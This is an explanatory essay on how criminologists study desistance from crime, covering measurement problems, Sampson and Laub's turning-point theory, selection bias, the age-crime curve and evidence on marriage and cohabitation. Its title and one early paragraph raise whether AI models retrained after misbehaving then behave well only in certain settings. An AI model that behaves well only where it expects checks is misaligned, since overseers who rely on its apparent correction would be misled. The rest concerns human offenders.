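# Desistance from crime through new relationships, work and a break from old networks, and what it suggests for corrected AI models

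## What desistance is and how its causes are studied

Desistance from crime is the process by which a person who has offended repeatedly stops and does not start again. Most offenders eventually stop. Criminologists long focused on why people start offending, and research on stopping grew quickly only from the late 1980s. A journal editor once asked two of the field's leading figures to remove "desistance" from a paper because, the editor said, it was not a word. Researchers have since proposed many causes, including growing older, marrying, finding steady work, joining the army, moving away, losing touch with delinquent friends, and coming to see oneself differently. They disagree about which of these cause desistance and which only accompany a change already under way.

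The dispute also bears on the newer problem of whether AI models that are retrained after behaving badly, and then deployed, behave well only in certain settings. How much the human evidence can help depends on how reliably researchers can establish that someone has stopped offending and why.

### Deciding who has stopped

*Understanding Desistance from Crime* (Laub and Sampson, 2001) distinguishes desistance from termination. Termination is the point at which a person stops offending, in practice the date of their last crime. Desistance is the process that leads to that point and then keeps the person from offending again. Laub and Sampson compare it to the end of a marriage, where the divorce has a date but the process of separating happens before, during and after it.

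A temporary pause in offending looks the same as a permanent stop while it lasts. The criminologist David Farrington warned that even ten years without a crime do not guarantee that a person has stopped for good, and Weaver, in *Understanding Desistance*, cites the suggestion that only the person's death can settle the matter. Rocque (2021), in *But What Does It Mean?*, a review for the US National Institute of Justice, instead defines desistance as a decline in a person's underlying risk of offending, so someone can be desisting and still commit the occasional crime. The definition fits many real lives, but it is harder to check because nobody can observe a risk directly.

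Recidivism, a simpler idea than desistance, means committing a new offence after punishment or release. According to the National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), the usual American practice is to count arrests, convictions or returns to prison, typically over three years.

An invented career shows how much hangs on such choices. Frank leaves prison on his 24th birthday and commits no crime for two years. At 26 he breaks into three houses, and the police never connect him with them. At 28 they arrest him for shoplifting, and a court fines him. At 31 he steals tools from his employer, who never finds out. After that he commits no offence until he dies at 70. Here is whether a study would count him as a desister if it asked about the whole period since his release:

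| Measure | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's own honest account | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rearrest | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Return to prison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After two years, all three measures wrongly count Frank as having stopped, an error that criminologists call false desistance. After ten years he has stopped, yet two of the measures still class him as a failure, and the prison measure is right only by luck. A survey covering only the past twelve months would also be right at that point, though it would have been wrong earlier. No row of the table shows that Frank went from burglary to shoplifting to pilfering. The National Academies give a similar case of an armed robber whom the police later arrest for shoplifting. He is a recidivist on the usual count, but he is quite possibly on his way out of crime. They recommend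 recording how often people offend, how seriously, and how long they go before a new offence, as well as whether they reoffend.

Real studies show gaps as wide as those in the table. Laub and Sampson cite research by Marc LeBlanc and Marcel Fréchette on young male delinquents, in which 62 percent had desisted according to official records, but only 11 percent had done so by age 30 according to their own reports. The direction of the gap can depend on which offences are counted. In a long-running study of 411 London boys that Rocque describes, the average age of desistance was about 35 by self-report and 25 by convictions. When the researchers excluded fraud and theft from work, which people are seldom caught for and continue into middle age, the average was 19.5 by self-report and about 23 by convictions. The choice of statistical method also affects who counts as having desisted. One team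 used two methods on the same young people, and the methods agreed on who had desisted in under 5 percent of cases.

Each source of data has weaknesses. Surveys depend on respondents' honesty and memory. Official records omit undetected crimes and reflect police activity as well as offending. The effect of police activity matters when studying causes, because a man who moves to a town where the police don't know him may be arrested less often even if his conduct stays the same.

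Time in custody also distorts arrest records. Bucklen, in *Desistance-Focused Criminal Justice Practice*, gives the example of a man who was arrested five times in one year, then spent four years in a county jail before going to state prison. After his release, he was arrested once a year for five years. His arrests fell from five to one per year of freedom. Averaged over calendar years, however, his arrest rate appears unchanged at one a year, because the five years before prison include the four he spent in jail.

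Studies of desistance need to follow people for many years because people can relapse even after years of abstinence. In one follow-up of people with alcohol dependence, 45 percent relapsed after two years of abstinence, but only 9 percent after five. For crime, Rocque recommends following people for at least nine or ten years, roughly the time it takes for a former offender's risk to fall to that of people with no conviction. Other researchers, using somewhat different benchmarks, put this time at five to seven years. Government figures show that police rearrested about 68 percent of people leaving American state prisons within three years and 83 percent within nine. Most programme evaluations stop at three years or sooner, so they provide much more evidence about early relapse than about desistance.

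### The Boston delinquents and the theory built on them

Few studies come near the length that Rocque asks for. The most influential one began in 1940, when Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck of Harvard Law School started collecting data on 500 delinquent boys from Massachusetts reform schools and 500 boys with no record of delinquency, all aged ten to seventeen. The Gluecks matched each delinquent boy with a non-delinquent one on age, ethnicity, IQ and residence in poor parts of Boston, and gathered information on both groups at about ages 14, 25 and 32. They also talked to teachers, neighbours and employers and searched the files of several agencies.

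Between 1987 and 1993, Sampson and Laub rebuilt and reanalysed the Gluecks' data, as they recount in *A Life-Course View of the Development of Crime* (2005). They then traced criminal and death records for the 500 delinquents up to age 70 and interviewed 52 of them. Fourteen of the 52 had persisted in crime, nineteen had desisted and nineteen had gone in and out of it. The researchers chose the men to get a spread of criminal careers, so these numbers don't show how common each path was.

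Sampson and Laub drew from this material a theory of age-graded informal social control, which holds that crime becomes more likely when a person's bond to society weakens. The control is "informal" because it comes from people with whom someone has a tie, such as a wife or a foreman, rather than from police or courts. It is "age-graded" because the ties that matter change over a lifetime, from parents in childhood to school and friends in adolescence, and then to marriage, work and military service. A bad childhood makes later crime more likely, partly because early offending and time in custody reduce a person's chances of forming adult ties. But a strong tie formed at 25 can still lead someone away from crime.

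Sampson and Laub call an event that changes the course of a person's life a turning point. They attribute its effect mainly to what follows, such as attachment to a spouse or stability in a job. A man does not have to decide to reform. Laub and Sampson describe men who gradually invested so much in a marriage or a job that they had too much to lose, and who had stopped offending almost without noticing. This is the sharpest difference between their theory and those that require a decision or a change of identity first, although Laub and Sampson also leave room for choice and report that the men who desisted came to see themselves differently.

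From their interviews they concluded that turning points share four features, each to a varying degree:

1. They "knife off" the past from the present, that is, they break the person's links with old associates, places or roles.
2. They bring supervision and monitoring, together with new relationships that offer support and a chance to grow.
3. They change the person's routine and give it structure.
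4. They leave room for a new identity.

Suppose a man joins a road crew two hundred miles from home. His old friends can no longer drop by. A foreman notices when he is late, and an older workmate lends him money and teaches him to run the machines. He gets up at five, so he has to give up most of what he used to do at midnight. After a year he may describe himself as a machine operator. These features are hard to test separately because one event, such as this new job, can bring all of them within a few weeks.

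The sample is limited to men who came of age in what Laub and Sampson call a "favored historical context", with low unemployment, growing national wealth and generous benefits for veterans. Ties to an employer may have been easier to form and more worth keeping in 1950 than they are for men leaving prison now.

### Selection

The long-standing objection to the theory is that men do not get wives and jobs at random. Men who are already giving up crime may be more likely to marry, look for work and keep it. Criminologists call this selection, and it can produce a large difference in offending between men with and without wives or jobs, even if marriage and work have no effect.

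Suppose 200 men leave prison, and a steady job has no effect on crime. Half of the men are ready to stop offending, and 20 percent of them will reoffend. The other half are not ready, and 60 percent of them will reoffend. Of the ready men, 60 find a steady job, while only 20 of the unready men do.

Among the 80 men with jobs, 12 ready men and 12 unready men reoffend, for a total of 24, or 30 percent. Among the 120 men without jobs, 8 ready men and 48 unready men reoffend, for a total of 56, or 47 percent. Jobs seem to have cut reoffending by 17 percentage points, even though the example assumes they had no effect.

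If the data recorded who was ready, a researcher could compare equally ready men, and the difference due to readiness would vanish. But studies record age, prior arrests and schooling, which are poor stand-ins for readiness. Laub and Sampson (2019), in *Life-Course and Developmental Criminology*, suspect that their field has adjusted for too many things rather than too few. If marriage reduces crime by keeping a man away from his friends, a study that compares only men who spend equal time with friends removes part of the effect it set out to measure.

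They also regard selection as a question of theory as well as method, and they have a point. When a man takes a job because he wants a different life, and the job then makes that life possible, there may be no clear answer to whether his wish or the job was the real cause. A study can sometimes answer the narrower question of whether he would have offended more without the job.

### Four ways of getting at cause

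A within-person comparison looks at the same man in different periods of his life. If a man had six arrests in six unmarried years and one arrest in four married years, his yearly rate fell from 1 to 0.25. Anything about him that was the same in both periods, such as his childhood or his IQ, cannot explain the fall. He was older when married, so the analyst also has to allow for the usual decline of crime with age, as Sampson and Laub did. The design cannot rule out a change in the man himself just before the wedding. If he gave up drinking in March and married in June, the analyst would attribute the effect of sobriety to the marriage. Adjusting for his earlier record of crime and marriage helps only to the extent that the record reflects the change.

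A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning jobs by chance. If 100 of the 200 men are picked at random to get jobs, each group will contain about 50 ready and 50 unready men. About 40 percent of each group will reoffend, so the job will correctly appear useless. Randomisation balances the groups on every characteristic, recorded or not, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups get larger. Rocque prefers trials to any statistical model for judging whether a programme works. But researchers cannot randomise marriage. A trial of a job programme tests the effect of offering a particular job to the kind of people who enrol, some of whom turn it down or quit. Even if the result is positive, researchers cannot tell from it whether the wages, the foreman or the early mornings reduced reoffending.

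Sometimes an outside event divides people into groups that researchers can compare, as when a government drafts men by lottery or a hurricane destroys some neighbourhoods and spares others. Researchers call this a natural experiment. Laub and Sampson describe one by the sociologist Patrick Sharkey, who studied whether a nearby killing affects children's test scores. Sharkey compared children in the same Chicago neighbourhoods who happened to be tested at different times relative to a local homicide. Although families choose where to live, they did not choose that timing. Such a design rules out selection only if the event struck people regardless of whether they were ready to change. Even then, a hurricane that moves a man away from his friends may also destroy his home and bring him relief money, and researchers cannot tell from the design alone which of these mattered.

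Researchers use the last tool, the instrumental variable, when chance affects whether people reach a turning point but doesn't fully determine it. Suppose a city can help only half of 2,000 released men find work and chooses them by lottery. Of the chosen men, 60 percent get a steady job, and 20 percent of the others find one anyway. Later, 36 percent of the chosen men reoffend, compared with 40 percent of the others. Comparing men with jobs to men without would reintroduce the problem of selection, so the researcher compares all the chosen men with all the others and finds a gap of 4 percentage points. The lottery put an extra 40 of every 100 chosen men into work. If it reduced reoffending only by doing that, the effect of a job for those extra men is 4 divided by 0.4, or a drop of 10 percentage points.

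This estimate is valid only if the draw affected the men solely through work. If the men who were drawn also got a caseworker who found them housing, the calculation counts the caseworker's effect as part of the job's, and in most studies no test can fully rule this out. The estimate also covers only men whose employment depended on the draw, leaving out those who would have found work regardless and those who would never have taken it. It is also unreliable when the draw has little effect on employment. If the draw had moved only 2 extra men in a hundred into work, the researcher would divide by 0.02, and a chance difference of one percentage point between the groups would appear as an effect of 50 points.

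## How much of stopping is due to age

Offending rises steeply through the teens, peaks at about 17 or 18, and then falls, fast at first and more slowly for the rest of life. Criminologists call this pattern the age-crime curve and have found it in many countries, periods and kinds of data. It complicates the claim that marriage or a job makes people stop, because most people who commit crimes at 19 will commit fewer at 29 whatever happens to them in between.

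In 1983 the criminologists Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson used this regularity to attack much of their own field. They argued that the curve takes the same form in every society, period and social group and for every kind of offence, and that no social or psychological variable then in use could explain it. If offending falls at the same pace among married and single people, for example, marriage cannot explain the decline. They also held that the causes of crime are the same at every age, and that a single survey of people of different ages therefore teaches researchers as much as following the same people for decades.

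Hirschi and Gottfredson (1986), in *Distinction Between Crime and Criminality*, separated crime, which is what people do, from criminality, which is their underlying tendency to do it. They held that the tendency stays the same through life while the acts become rarer, for reasons they took to be biological. On this view, a man who is reckless at 20 is still reckless at 50, but he commits fewer burglaries. He may still drink heavily, gamble and avoid work. Laub and Sampson point out that Gottfredson and Hirschi regard such behaviour as equivalent to crime. If Gottfredson and Hirschi are right, a theory of turning points has little about desistance left to explain.

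### A decline mistaken for an effect

Even someone who rejects the biological explanation has to account for the decline in arrests with age. Suppose police make 1,000 arrests among 1,000 men in the year the men are 20, and the number falls by 8 percent every year after that. All the men marry on their 25th birthdays, and marriage has no effect on them.

| Before the wedding | Arrests | After the wedding | Arrests |
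|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20 | 1,000 | Age 25 | 659 |
| Age 21 | 920 | Age 26 | 606 |
| Age 22 | 846 | Age 27 | 558 |
| Age 23 | 779 | Age 28 | 513 |
| Age 24 | 716 | Age 29 | 472 |
| Total | 4,261 | Total | 2,808 |

A researcher who compares the five years before a wedding with the five years after it finds 34 percent fewer arrests and may credit marriage with the whole drop, though marriage caused none of it. The drop is smaller over shorter periods, at 8 percent with one year on either side and 22 percent with three.

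Comparing the husbands with similar men who stay single separates the effect of marriage from that of age. If the arrests of 1,000 such single men also fall by 34 percent between the two periods, the apparent effect of marriage disappears. If marriage instead cuts arrests by a fifth from the wedding day on, the husbands' total for the later period drops to about 2,246. That is 47 percent below their earlier total, but only 20 percent below the single men's 2,808, and the 20 percent is the true effect. Within-person comparisons are especially likely to credit marriage with the effect of age, because a man's married years usually come after his unmarried ones.

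### What might lie behind the decline

Sociologists disputed the claim that the curve could not be explained. Greenberg (1985), in *Age, Crime, and Social Explanation*, credited Hirschi and Gottfredson with drawing attention to the whole life cycle, but argued that they had misread the evidence on different offences, groups and countries. Greenberg also rejected their case against two older theories, strain theory, which traces crime to pressures such as wanting things one cannot afford, and control theory, which traces it, as Sampson and Laub do, to weak social bonds. Both change with age. A boy of 16 may want clothes and nights out but have no wage. By 30 he may have a wage and a family to lose. Greenberg concluded that ideas like these could explain much of the variation in the curve.

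Part of the dispute came from the word "invariant". Britt, in *Constancy and Change in the U.S. Age Distribution of Crime* (1992), criticized Hirschi and Gottfredson for never defining it and distinguished two meanings. The age-crime curve might have the same parameters everywhere, such as peak age and rate of decline, or it might have only the same mathematical form, rising to one peak and then falling. The second claim is weaker and much easier to defend, but if only that claim is true, social causes could still have a large effect on when people stop and how fast.

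Psychologists have examined whether young people stop offending because they mature. *Psychosocial Maturity and Desistance From Crime* (Steinberg, Cauffman and Monahan, 2015) drew on interviews with 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix over the seven years after they were convicted of serious crimes. Most stopped offending as they got older, and those who stopped tended to develop better impulse control and give more thought to the future. Those who kept offending lagged behind the others in maturity.

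Young people also become better at resisting their friends' influence and find crime less exciting. In *Pathways to honesty*, a December 2025 paper covering ages 14 to 26, resistance to peer influence was still rising at age 20, while the perceived thrill of crime was falling by about 0.11 points a year from an average score of 1.60. Both changes slowed with age, much as the age-crime curve flattens.

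Laub and Sampson cite research in which offenders came to dread prison more as they aged. They also describe a study by Peter Hoffman and James Beck in which recidivism fell with age even after the researchers accounted for prior record. Hoffman and Beck called this decline "burnout", but the term doesn't explain why it happens.

Poverty is a less likely explanation. Brown and Males argued in 2011 from Californian data that teenagers offend more than adults only because they are poorer. Shulman, Steinberg and Piquero rejected that argument in *The age-crime curve in adolescence and early adulthood* (2013).

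Maturity is a plausible explanation for why people stop offending as they age, but it could come from biology or social ties. Parts of the brain involved in impulse control are still developing in the late teens and early twenties, which fits a biological explanation. But Laub and Sampson suggest that self-control can also grow as a person's social ties strengthen. For example, a young man who has to be at work at six may learn patience there.

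### How much the measured changes account for

In 2013, Gary Sweeten, Alex Piquero and Laurence Steinberg directly tested the claim that the effect of age on crime cannot be explained, using the same long-running project in Philadelphia and Phoenix. Their sample of more than 1,300 serious young offenders was 86 percent male and on average 16 and a half years old at the first interview. The project followed them for seven years and repeatedly measured their circumstances and attitudes. According to ASU News' *Age and the decline in crime*, the researchers started with the fall in offending between ages 15 and 25. They then estimated how far offending would have fallen if 40 measured factors, from gang membership to impulse control, had stayed constant. They treated the decline that remained as the direct effect of age.

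About 31 percent of it remained, so the 40 variables together accounted for 69 percent. The researchers also tested each family of explanations separately:

| Explanation | Examples of what they measured | Share of the decline it accounted for alone |
|---|---|---|
| Social learning | Delinquent friends, pressure from them, gangs | 49% |
| Strain | Homelessness, moving house, being a victim of crime | 40% |
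| Social control | Relationships, children, school, probation | 26% |
| Psychosocial maturity | Impulse control, self-regulation | 24% |
| Procedural justice | Seeing the law as fair and legitimate | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the explanations overlap. A boy who leaves a gang loses some delinquent friends and is less likely to be stabbed, so the same change counts under both the learning and strain explanations. Only 16 of the 40 variables were statistically significant.

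This is strong evidence against the claim that nothing measurable explains the curve, but weaker evidence about causes. A young man may stop offending because he sees less of his old friends, or see less of them because he has stopped. In both cases, seeing less of them would statistically explain part of the decline. Both the explained 69 percent and the remainder may also mix social and biological causes. Impulse control counts toward the 69 percent but may have biological roots, and the remainder may include social changes that the interviews missed or measured badly. Sweeten had expected to eliminate the age effect and was surprised that some remained. The study also covers only the steep part of the curve, up to about age 25.

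### The men who offended most

The best evidence on later life comes from the Glueck men, the Boston delinquents whom Sampson and Laub traced to age 70. Some theories predict that a small group of offenders will not show the usual decline in crime with age. The psychologist Terrie Moffitt, for example, distinguished teenagers who offend for only a few years from "life-course persistent" offenders, whose behaviour she attributed to lasting psychological and neurological deficits.

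In *Life-Course Desisters?*, Sampson and Laub looked for a group of men whose offending did not fall with age. They grouped the men both by the risks visible in childhood and adolescence and, using a statistical model, by the shape of their criminal careers. Either way, crime eventually fell in every group, including the men who had offended most. Childhood risk did not predict well how a man's offending would change over the long run. Death records matter in such studies because high-rate offenders are more likely to die early, and without the records a man who has died can look like one who has stopped offending.

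More recent data show the same thing over a shorter span. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, used a similar model on the arrest records of 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. The most frequently arrested group, under 5 percent of the sample, averaged 1.44 arrests a year at age 19 and 0.55 at age 30. Their arrest rate fell by about 8 percent a year, as in the example of the 1,000 husbands.

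Offending declines with age even among the worst offenders, which supports Hirschi and Gottfredson's argument. But a theory of desistance still has to explain why one man stops at 22 and another at 50, not just that both stop "sooner or later". The fall in arrests among the Glueck men also doesn't show that ageing alone caused the decline, since many of them were also marrying, working and losing touch with old friends.

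### A curve that moves

Recent arrest data fit the invariance thesis less well. Researchers at the Public Policy Institute of California examined arrests for violent felonies, over which police have relatively little discretion. Among Californians aged 18 to 22, the arrest rate fell from 1,712 per 100,000 in 1994 to 840 in 2019, while it rose among people in their late thirties and older. By 2018, the rate for 18-year-olds was below the average for all adults up to 52, and the peak had moved to the late twenties and early thirties.

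In *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?* (2024), Tuttle found that the overall national arrest rate for men in 2019 peaked at age 27 instead of around 18. But when Tuttle followed each birth cohort, meaning people born at about the same time, arrests still followed the familiar curve. A snapshot of one year compares men from different cohorts, so it can show arrests rising with age even when men are arrested less as they get older. Suppose that men born in 1992 had 12 arrests per 100 at age 19 and 8 at age 27, and that men born in 2000 had only 6 at age 19. A snapshot of 2019 would show 6 arrests per 100 at age 19 and 8 at age 27, although the older men's rate had fallen by a third.

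*Has Postponed Entry into Adult Roles Modified U.S. Age-Crime Curves?* (2025) gives a more cautious picture. It compares several offences between 1980 and 2019 and finds that the peak was still in the late teens, but that the sharp teenage spike in minor offences had flattened because teenage arrests fell sharply and arrests in middle age rose. Both papers report the collapse in teenage arrests, though they differ on the peak. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025), juveniles made up 19 percent of American arrests in 1980 and about 7 percent in 2024, though their arrest rate has risen by 14 percent since 2020.

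The Chicago data allow comparisons between children who had similar starts in life but were born in different years. Neil and colleagues compared people born between 1979 and 1988 with people born between 1994 and 1996. The probability of belonging to the group with almost no arrests was 74 percent in the older cohorts and 88 percent in the younger one. The gap widened after adjusting for self-control, parents' receipt of welfare, sex, ethnicity and immigrant background. Sampson, who pursues the comparison in his 2026 book *Marked by Time*, told the Harvard Gazette in *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026) that children with high self-control in the older cohorts had the same arrest rate at age 20 as children with low self-control in the youngest. Within each cohort low self-control still predicted arrest, as Hirschi and Gottfredson would expect, but how often children with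 low self-control were later arrested depended on when they were born.

Changes in policing explain some of this change. Drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70 percent between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat, and arrests for public disorder fell by more than 90 percent. A teenager smoking a joint in 2012 was less likely to be arrested than one in 1998. But police leniency is a poor explanation for the drop in violent felonies in California, or for the fact that older cohorts in Chicago were about twice as likely to use a gun as younger ones.

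A purely biological explanation of the age-crime curve cannot easily account for such changes. The violent felony arrest rate of young Californians halved between 1994 and 2019, though teenage brains did not start maturing on a different timetable. Among Californians born between 1962 and 1966, the rate rose from 1,054 per 100,000 at ages 18 to 22 to 1,234 at ages 28 to 32, because a national wave of violence arrived as they were getting older and outweighed the effect of ten years of ageing. Their record is evidence against the view that biology sets the shape of the curve and history only its height.

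Biology in a broader sense may still matter. In Vital City's *Does When We're Born Make Us Who We Are?*, Sampson says that the Chicago infants with higher lead levels later showed more antisocial behaviour, and that lead exposure fell most in the poorest communities. Lead acts on the body, but how much a child takes in depends on when and where they grow up.

Changes in the age curve between generations also complicate the correction for age. Californians born between 1982 and 1986 followed the textbook pattern, and their violent felony arrest rate fell by about 4 percent a year between their early twenties and about 30. Suppose a researcher uses that rate to predict arrests among the 1,000 husbands, whose arrests were really falling by 8 percent a year. The researcher expects arrests to drop by 18 percent after the wedding, observes a drop of 34 percent, and concludes that marriage cut them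 by 19 percent, when the whole effect comes from using the wrong curve. Sampson's team saw a similar error in real data when a prediction model trained on the older Chicago cohort overpredicted the younger cohort's arrests by 50 to 90 percent. Single men from the same birth years and with similar records are a safer comparison for the husbands, provided that the two groups were on the same path before the wedding.

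## Marriage, parenthood and the dispute over cause

Most studies find that men commit less crime while they are married. Criminologists dispute how much of the difference is due to selection, since a man who is already giving up crime is more likely to marry.

Lyngstad and Skardhamar (2013), in *Understanding the Marriage Effect*, list four ways a wife might reduce a man's offending: supervision, support from her and her relatives, a new routine and a new view of himself. These closely match the features of turning points in general.

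In *Trajectories of Change in Criminal Offending*, Laub, Nagin and Sampson (1998) explained the timing of desistance by comparing a social bond to an investment that grows gradually. A man who steals a month after his wedding risks a month-old marriage. Six years later, he could also lose a home, two children and in-laws who lend him money. If this is right, offending should fall slowly as the bond grows rather than drop sharply on the wedding day.

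The criminal histories of the 500 Boston delinquents fitted this prediction. Men who married early and whose marriages became close stopped offending soonest, and the effect of a good marriage grew over the years. Laub and Sampson add that the childhood traits that predict delinquency were poor predictors of which delinquents would later stop, which makes it harder to argue that the men with good marriages had simply been less troubled as boys. But the closeness that the researchers treated as a cause may partly have resulted from the men's better behavior, since a wife will find it easier to feel close to a husband who comes home at night and stays out of jail.

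Evidence over shorter periods has the same weakness. Laub and Sampson describe a study by Julie Horney, Wayne Osgood and Ineke Marshall, who tracked serious offenders month by month over two to three years. Moving in with a wife doubled a man's odds of stopping, compared with moving away from her, and moving away doubled his odds of starting again. These changes happened too quickly for childhood or ageing to explain them. But a wife may throw her husband out because he has gone back to drugs, and the drugs may then lead to the crime. Men who lived with a girlfriend offended more, so sharing a home was not enough.

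### Comparing a man's married and unmarried years

In *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?* (2006), Sampson, Laub and Wimer made the best-known attempt to deal with selection. They followed 475 of the Boston men from age 17 to 32 and 52 of them to age 70, and compared each man's married years with his unmarried ones. In both groups, the odds of committing a crime were on average about 35 percent lower when a man was married. A man with a 20 percent chance of offending in a given year while unmarried would have about a 14 percent chance while married.

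The estimate comes from inverse probability of treatment weighting, which gives extra weight to people whose marital status is unlikely given their record. Suppose 100 men had no arrests last year and 100 had at least one. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second marry. Suppose also that marriage halves a man's chance of offending, from 20 to 10 percent in the first group and from 60 to 30 percent in the second.

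| Group | Men | Later offend | Weight | Men after weighting | Offenders after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrests, married | 50 | 5 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 | 100 | 10 |
| No arrests, single | 50 | 10 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 | 100 | 20 |
| Arrests, married | 20 | 6 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Arrests, single | 80 | 48 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 | 60 |

Without weights, 11 of the 70 husbands offend (16 percent) and 58 of the 130 single men do (45 percent), so marriage seems to cut offending by about two thirds. This overstates the effect, because most of the husbands come from the group with no arrests. To correct for this, the researcher weights each man by 1 divided by the probability that he would have the marital status he has. A husband with a recent arrest had a one in five chance of marrying, so he counts as five men. After weighting, half of the husbands and half of the single men have arrests.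 Now 40 of 200 husbands offend and 80 of 200 single men do, which gives the true effect: marriage halves offending.

When the data cover many years, the researcher multiplies the yearly probabilities. A man who stayed single in one year (probability 0.8) and married in the next (probability 0.5) gets a weight of 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 2.5.

Weighting has an advantage over ordinary statistical adjustment. Suppose marriage at 22 keeps a man from being arrested at 23, and his clean record helps keep the marriage going at 24. Comparing only men with equal records at 23 would remove part of the benefit of marriage, the kind of over-adjustment that Laub and Sampson worry about. Weighting avoids this by using the record only to estimate how likely a man was to be married.

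Weighting cannot correct for anything the data leave out. In another version of the example with 100 men without arrests, marriage has no effect on offending. Fifty of the men have recently given up drinking, which no record shows, and 40 of these marry. Only 10 of the 50 drinkers marry. If 10 percent of the sober men and 30 percent of the drinkers offend, then 14 percent of the husbands and 26 percent of the single men offend. All 100 men have the same weight of 2, so weighting does not remove this gap, even though marriage did not cause it.

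In *How Much Can We Trust Causal Interpretations of Fixed-Effects Estimators*, Bjerk used American survey data to show that unrecorded changes of this kind can seriously distort comparisons of the same person over time, and that weighting may make the distortion worse. A plausible reason is that the largest weights go to married men who had seemed unlikely to marry, and these men are also the most likely to have changed in some way the data missed.

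### The years before the wedding

A 2015 review with the same main title, *Does marriage reduce crime?* (Skardhamar, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015), reached a much less favourable conclusion. Most of the 58 studies it examined found less crime among people who married, especially among men and in close marriages. But the reviewers judged that none had produced an estimate free of selection bias. Few had checked whether the marriage came before the fall in offending, and in some that did, the fall came first.

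Lyngstad and Skardhamar had made this check on a large scale. They studied all 120,821 men in Norway who married for the first time between 1995 and 2001 at ages 20 to 50, and used police records to estimate the men's odds of at least one offence in each year. The table compares these odds with those in the year of the wedding.

| Time | Any offence | Serious crime |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years before | 67% higher | 45% higher |
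| 3 years before | 39% higher | 21% higher |
| 1 year before | 11% higher | 4% higher |
| 1 year after | 7% higher | 10% higher |
| 3 years after | 7% higher | 27% higher |
| 5 years after | 12% higher | 26% higher |

The odds of any offence fell by 40 percent over the five years before the wedding and rose slightly afterwards. Five years after the wedding, more than half of the improvement in serious crime had disappeared. Lyngstad and Skardhamar suggest that men with a tendency to offend marry during an unusually calm period, and that some later return to offending.

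Some of the fall before the wedding is probably ordinary ageing, because the researchers adjusted for a man's age when he married but not for his growing older each year. But ageing should also have reduced offending after the wedding, which makes the rise harder to reconcile with a strong effect of marriage. The Norwegian data don't include a group of similar men who stayed single, so nobody can tell whether the husbands would have offended even more if they had not married.

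Massenkoff and Rose (2022), in *Family Formation and Crime*, linked arrest records from Washington State to births, marriages and divorces, and compared people around the time of their wedding with people of the same age who married later. Arrests fell gradually by about half before the wedding, among both men and women, and then levelled off. The people who married later went through a similar decline as their own weddings approached. The data include only couples who had a child together at some point, but for them the wedding clearly came at the end of the decline.

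The relationship may still have caused the change. Two of the Boston men said their turning point came when they met their wives. Massenkoff and Rose mention another man in Sampson and Laub's work, Leonard, whose wife told him before they married, "Your friends or me." If such ultimatums work, a man's offending will fall before the wedding because of his future wife.

### Living together

Studies of cohabitation can measure changes nearer the start of a relationship than studies of marriage can. Airaksinen, Aaltonen and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between cohabitation, marriage, and suspected crime*, followed 638,118 young Finns for 17 years. The risk of becoming a suspect in a crime was 40 to 65 percent lower among people who lived with a partner or spouse than among single people. The same people's risk was 25 to 50 percent lower when they lived with a partner or spouse than when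 they were single. Fixed differences between people therefore explain part of the gap but not all of it. Marriage brought no reduction beyond that from living together.

In the United States, marriage does seem to go with a larger reduction in offending than living together does. Gottlieb and Sugie (2019), in *Marriage, Cohabitation, and Crime*, used yearly interviews in which 8,496 young adults reported which of six kinds of offence they had committed. Compared with their own single years, people reported 13 percent fewer kinds when they had just moved in with a partner and 29 percent fewer once they had lived together for at least a year. They reported 35 percent fewer when they had gone straight from single life to marriage, and 55 percent fewer in settled marriages.

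These figures look like the growing investment that Laub, Nagin and Sampson described. But couples with a violent or unreliable partner often break up in the first year, so the couples who last longer are a favourable selection. Among the settled couples, Gottlieb and Sugie found no link between the length of the relationship and offending, which counts against a benefit that keeps growing.

Their estimates also depended on when they measured the relationship. Using the previous year's interview counts couples who have since separated as still together, and cohabitation then appears to reduce the variety of offences by only 11 percent. Using the current year's interview more than doubles that figure, but includes some offences committed before the couple moved in together.

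### Brothers, matched men and a change in the law

Researchers in Sweden compared relatives to rule out family background as the explanation. *The role of marriage in criminal recidivism* (2017) covers 239,328 men and 72,280 women with a conviction before age 20. Men reoffended at a 45 percent lower rate once they married. Among pairs of brothers who both had a conviction, the rate was 47 percent lower. If married men reoffended less only because they came from better families, the difference between brothers should have been smaller. The paper concludes that the effect is probably largely causal, but comparing brothers cannot rule out personal changes that came before marriage, such as when a man stops drinking at 26 and marries at 27.

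Danish data suggest a much smaller effect. Andersen, Andersen and Skov (2015), in *Effect of Marriage and Spousal Criminality on Recidivism*, studied 102,839 men with previous convictions. Over one year, the men who had just married were 8 percentage points less likely to reoffend than those who stayed single. The gap shrank to 2 points when the researchers paired each husband with a single man whose age, income, schooling, criminal record and other characteristics gave him about the same chance of marrying.

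That 2-point gap may understate the effect of a relationship, because the researchers also matched the men on how long they had lived with a partner and how often they had offended in the past three years. If living with a woman reduces crime, the matching removed much of that benefit and left only what marrying added. On the other hand, an unrecorded influence that slightly more than doubled a man's odds of marrying could explain the remaining gap, and a decision to settle down might well be such an influence.

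The only natural experiment among these studies used a 2002 Danish reform that restricted arranged marriages among ethnic minorities until both partners were at least 24. *Restricting Arranged Marriage Opportunities for Danish Minority Youth* (Andersen, Andersen and Skov, 2022) found that the reform cut the marriage rate among young minority men by 24 percent at age 24 and by 10 percent at age 30, but did not change their risk of conviction.

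This design largely avoids selection, but it could easily miss a moderate effect. Suppose 40 in 100 men would have been married at 24 and the reform kept 10 of them single. If marriage would have cut those 10 men's convictions by a third, the reform would have raised convictions in the whole group by only about 4 percent. An arranged marriage at 22 may also do less to change a man's habits than one he has worked towards for years.

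Defenders of the marriage effect can still argue that a committed relationship reduces crime. A decline that begins years before the wedding fits their view if the bond starts to grow when a couple meet, and neither fixed traits nor family background seems to explain the whole difference. Defenders can also argue that a wedding changed a man's daily life more in Boston around 1950 than it does in Norway, where many couples already live together before marrying.

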